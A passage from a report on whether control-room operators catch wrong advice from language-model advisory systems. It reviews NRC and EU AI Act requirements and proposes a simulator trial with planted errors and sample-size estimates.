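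An advisory system could still pass without anyone learning whether crews catch its errors. The guidance lists many kinds of failure to simulate, but not plausible wrong advice. The company must measure situation awareness, but it also proposes which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. If awareness is in the second group, a design could pass even if crews had poor awareness, as long as the simulated plant stayed safe.

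The review applies to licence applications and amendments. At an existing plant, NRC staff look for a crew test if a change may alter the operators' tasks, unless the effect is minor. A tool that diagnoses alarms clearly alters their tasks. A company could argue that a document assistant does not, and if adding the assistant needs no licence amendment, NRC staff would not check that argument in this review.

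### Shorter reviews for new reactors

The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors. Under the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (March 2026), reviewers fit the depth of the review to the plant. They describe the plant and how people will run it, pick the features that may need review and the company studies to examine, choose the standards to apply, and put together a plan. They give priority to features that are important to safety or whose effects are uncertain. A language model in the control room should get priority because its effects are uncertain, even if it is not important to safety.

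When a company applies for an operating licence under the new Part 53 rule, reviewers normally examine how the design divides work between people and machines, how the company will staff the plant, and which human actions the plant relies on for safety. If the company says the plant relies on none, reviewers check how the company reached that conclusion. This minimum review does not include a crew test, so reviewers would have to decide that a particular plant needs one.

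The guidance covers new plants under Part 53, and staff may also use it for small or unconventional reactors under the older rules. It does not change reviews at existing large reactors, which are the ones now adopting language models. Morrow and Hughes Green say the NRC's current human-factors research covers remote operation, digital displays and autonomous plants, but they do not mention language models.

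### When the display is wrong

The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025) deals with a closely related problem. Its guidance is older than the date suggests, since it grew out of a 2010 draft and has been part of the NRC's design standards since 2020. It asks designers to find out:

- whether operators can detect a failed instrument
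- whether they could mistake an instrument failure for a real plant fault, or the reverse
- whether they should stop using a display once they know that it is faulty
- how well they can switch to a backup

The falling pressurizer level, which could mean a leak or a failed transmitter, is an example of the second problem. The NRC also wants operators to learn when to override a faulty system. It wants crew tests to include partial failures, which are harder to notice than total ones.

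These questions apply well to language models, but some of the remedies do not. The guidance calls for an alarm when a digital system fails and a clear mark on data the software could not validate. Both depend on the system detecting the problem. A language model that names the wrong cause may be running normally, so no alarm will sound. The company therefore has to find out whether the crew would notice the error.

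### A framework for testing language models

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose tests for language models in the nuclear industry. It adapts GONUKE, a 2015 framework for evaluating control rooms. GONUKE divides a project into four phases and lists three kinds of evaluation for each: experts compare the design with a standard, users try it, and researchers draw on what experienced operators know.

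GAINE keeps the first two kinds and replaces the third with comparisons between models. Its four phases are data, development, deployment and monitoring. Each of the 12 combinations of kind and phase has an automated version and a version with people. The two most relevant to control rooms are a test of users' real work before deployment and a periodic audit of that work afterwards.

Boring and colleagues consider human evaluation essential when an error could affect safety, or when a plausible answer may hide gaps in the model's knowledge. They also report that in tests of a small model that searches NRC documents, good automated scores did not always mean good results for users.

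However, GAINE helps a company decide when to involve people, and Boring and colleagues leave the question of what to measure to future work. A company could complete the user test by showing that operators finish their tasks and like the tool. The meal experiment suggests that users' approval would be weak evidence of independence.

### Whether students can stand in for operators

Licensed crews are scarce, so the NRC has looked for substitutes. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which university students acted as reactor operators on a simplified simulator. The students checked the state of equipment, watched for changes and carried out instructions. Watching for changes was always the hardest task and produced the highest workload.

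A fourth experiment used formerly licensed operators and a full-scope simulator. A former operator on the research team played the supervisor, which kept the sessions similar enough to compare with the students'. Hughes and colleagues say this experiment further validated the student findings.

That is encouraging for studies of displays and workload, but we can learn little from it about diagnosis, because the researchers avoided tasks that required knowledge of the plant, which the students lacked. The Berlin students did learn their small simulated plant well enough to diagnose its faults, so their results may be more useful for understanding the effects of wrong advice. But operators know far more about what a suspicious reading looks like. To find out how much this difference matters, someone would need to give students and operators the same wrong advice.

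### A test of operator independence

To measure independence directly, a trial could recruit crews from several plants and give a third of them the aid six months later than the rest. Until then, those crews would show what happens without it, a comparison that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked.

| Session | Crews with the aid | Waiting crews |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | No aid | No aid |
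| After training | Correct advice, missing advice, then wrong advice for half the crews | Same upsets, no aid |
| After six months | No aid, then correct and missing advice, then wrong advice for the other half | Same upsets, no aid |

Each crew receives wrong advice only once, at the end of a session, because seeing the aid fail made the Berlin students more careful. Missing advice can come earlier, because experiencing it did not help the students reject wrong diagnoses. The waiting crews face the upsets in the same order, so tiredness should affect both groups similarly.

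The wrong advice shown to operators in a test should come from the model itself, because invented errors would probably be easier to spot. Engineers can run the model on hundreds of simulated upsets and keep its mistakes, along with the explanations it gave.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Commission errors | The crew acts on the wrong advice |
| Omission errors | The crew misses a fault that the aid did not report, or notices it later than crews without the aid |
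| Verification | Share of the readings needed to test the advice that the crew opens and calls out before acting |
| Situation awareness | Questions about what is happening, why, and what will happen next |
| Procedure errors | The crew enters the wrong procedure, misses a branch, or carries out a step that no longer fits the plant |
| Good advice rejected | The crew overrules a correct diagnosis |

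The awareness questions must be the same for every crew, and the people who score the answers should not know which crews had the aid. This would avoid the main weaknesses of the formaldehyde experiment. A question about the tank level may remind an operator to check it, so when the advice is wrong, researchers should wait until the crew has acted before asking. Procedure scores should allow for several good courses of action.

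Researchers should test operators in a simulator rather than only ask them how they would respond. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not. It also cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. Researchers should therefore test whole crews rather than assume that a second person will catch the error.

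Two figures summarise the results. The harm from wrong advice is the share of crews that diagnose an upset correctly without the aid, minus the share that do so when the aid is wrong. The loss of skill is the fall in unaided performance among crews that have used the aid, minus any fall among the waiting crews. For example, if correct diagnoses without the aid fall from 90 to 78 percent among crews that used it, and from 90 to 86 percent among the waiting crews, the estimated loss of skill is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points.

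### Why rare errors need many crews

Suppose 10 percent of crews misdiagnose an upset without the aid, and 40 percent do so when the aid gives wrong advice. If *p* and *q* are these two shares, the number of crews needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)².

The factor 7.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Here *n* is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.09, or about 29.

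| Wrong diagnosis without the aid | Wrong diagnosis after wrong advice | Crews in each group | Pieces of advice needed if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 | 9,800 |

The last column shows why researchers should plant the errors in a simulator. If they waited for the aid to make 29 mistakes of its own, they would need about 1,450 pieces of advice. Some crews would see several of those mistakes and become more careful.

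The proposed design has three groups: crews that get wrong advice early, crews that get it after six months, and crews still waiting for the system. With 29 crews in each group, the study needs 87 crews, or about 15 plants with six crews each. Detecting a modest loss of skill could take more crews.

Real studies are much smaller. The study of emergencies by Roth and colleagues, published by the NRC, had at most 22 crews. In 2017, Idaho National Laboratory used a single three-person crew to compare three versions of a turbine control system. Samples this small may be enough to find a confusing screen, but not to measure how often crews follow wrong advice. Even if 22 out of 22 crews caught a wrong diagnosis, the true miss rate could be as high as 13 percent.

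A cheaper plan would use students or former operators on simple simulators to compare many designs, then test only the most promising one with licensed crews. Companies could also pool their results if they used the same upsets and scoring.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Suppliers must also enable those people to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much, especially when it gives recommendations. A separate article requires companies that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

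The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. An advisory system in a grid control room could qualify if its failure would endanger people or property. So may one at a nuclear station, since the station supplies electricity. A tool that only helps staff plan maintenance is less likely to qualify. Chemical plants and refineries are not on the list, but AI built into some regulated products, such as certain pressure equipment, can be high-risk under a separate provision.

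None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 addresses over-reliance more directly than the US guidance but demands less evidence. NUREG-0711 calls for a crew test, though it does not specify that the test include wrong advice, while Article 14 sets no test of whether people catch errors. The Act does require suppliers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance, and a supplier could include such a test. But an on-screen warning and an hour of training might seem sufficient, even though warnings alone did little in the Berlin experiments.

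### Chemical plants and grids

US process-safety rules require refineries and chemical plants to consider human factors when they analyse hazards, and to assess changes in technology, equipment or procedures before making them. Companies should treat a new advisory system as such a change, but the rules do not require companies to test the system with operators or simulate wrong advice.

US grid standards require operators to hold a certificate and some companies to use simulations in emergency training, but they do not require a test of how operators respond to wrong advice from software. An employer could add such a test to its training exercises at modest cost.

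| Control room | Main US requirement | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear station | Crew test for significant changes that the NRC reviews | May apply to safety components |
| Electricity grid | Operator certification and training | Applies to safety components |
| Refinery or chemical plant | Hazard analysis and review of changes | Mostly outside the list |

### Whether required oversight is real oversight

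A rule can ensure that a person is present and has the authority to reject advice, but not that the person will recognise when to do so. Stein gives the example of US Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, who twice fired on friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three people. The crews were overseeing the system, but their training had not put enough emphasis on checking its identifications independently.

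Requiring oversight without measuring it still has some value. Someone has to be able to stop the system, and Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds. But a company that never measures its operators' judgement cannot tell whether it has kept that benefit. Stein warns that the quality of oversight at installation may not predict its quality two years later, and recommends exercises without the AI and blind tests with deliberate errors. Stein writes about engineers who review safety documents, but both methods suit simulator training.

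NUREG-0711 calls for companies to monitor performance, with evidence that staff have kept the skills their training requires, rather than repeat the full crew test. If a plant gradually stops training operators to diagnose faults without the aid, the monitoring may stop covering that skill too. Outsiders would also find it hard to spot a decline. The NRC's *Human Factors* page offers reports on human-performance problems at each plant from 1998 to 2010, but listed later ones as unavailable when the agency last updated it in September 2024.

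A small test can give false confidence. If all six crews at one plant caught a wrong diagnosis, the true share that would miss it could still be nearly 40 percent. Companies could object that a larger test is too expensive, but nuclear crews already take an operating test every year. If 50 plants each added one simulated upset in which the system gives wrong advice, and all 300 crews caught it, the companies could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent would miss that error in a simulator. Crews would probably catch fewer such errors at work, because they may come to expect a trick in the yearly test.
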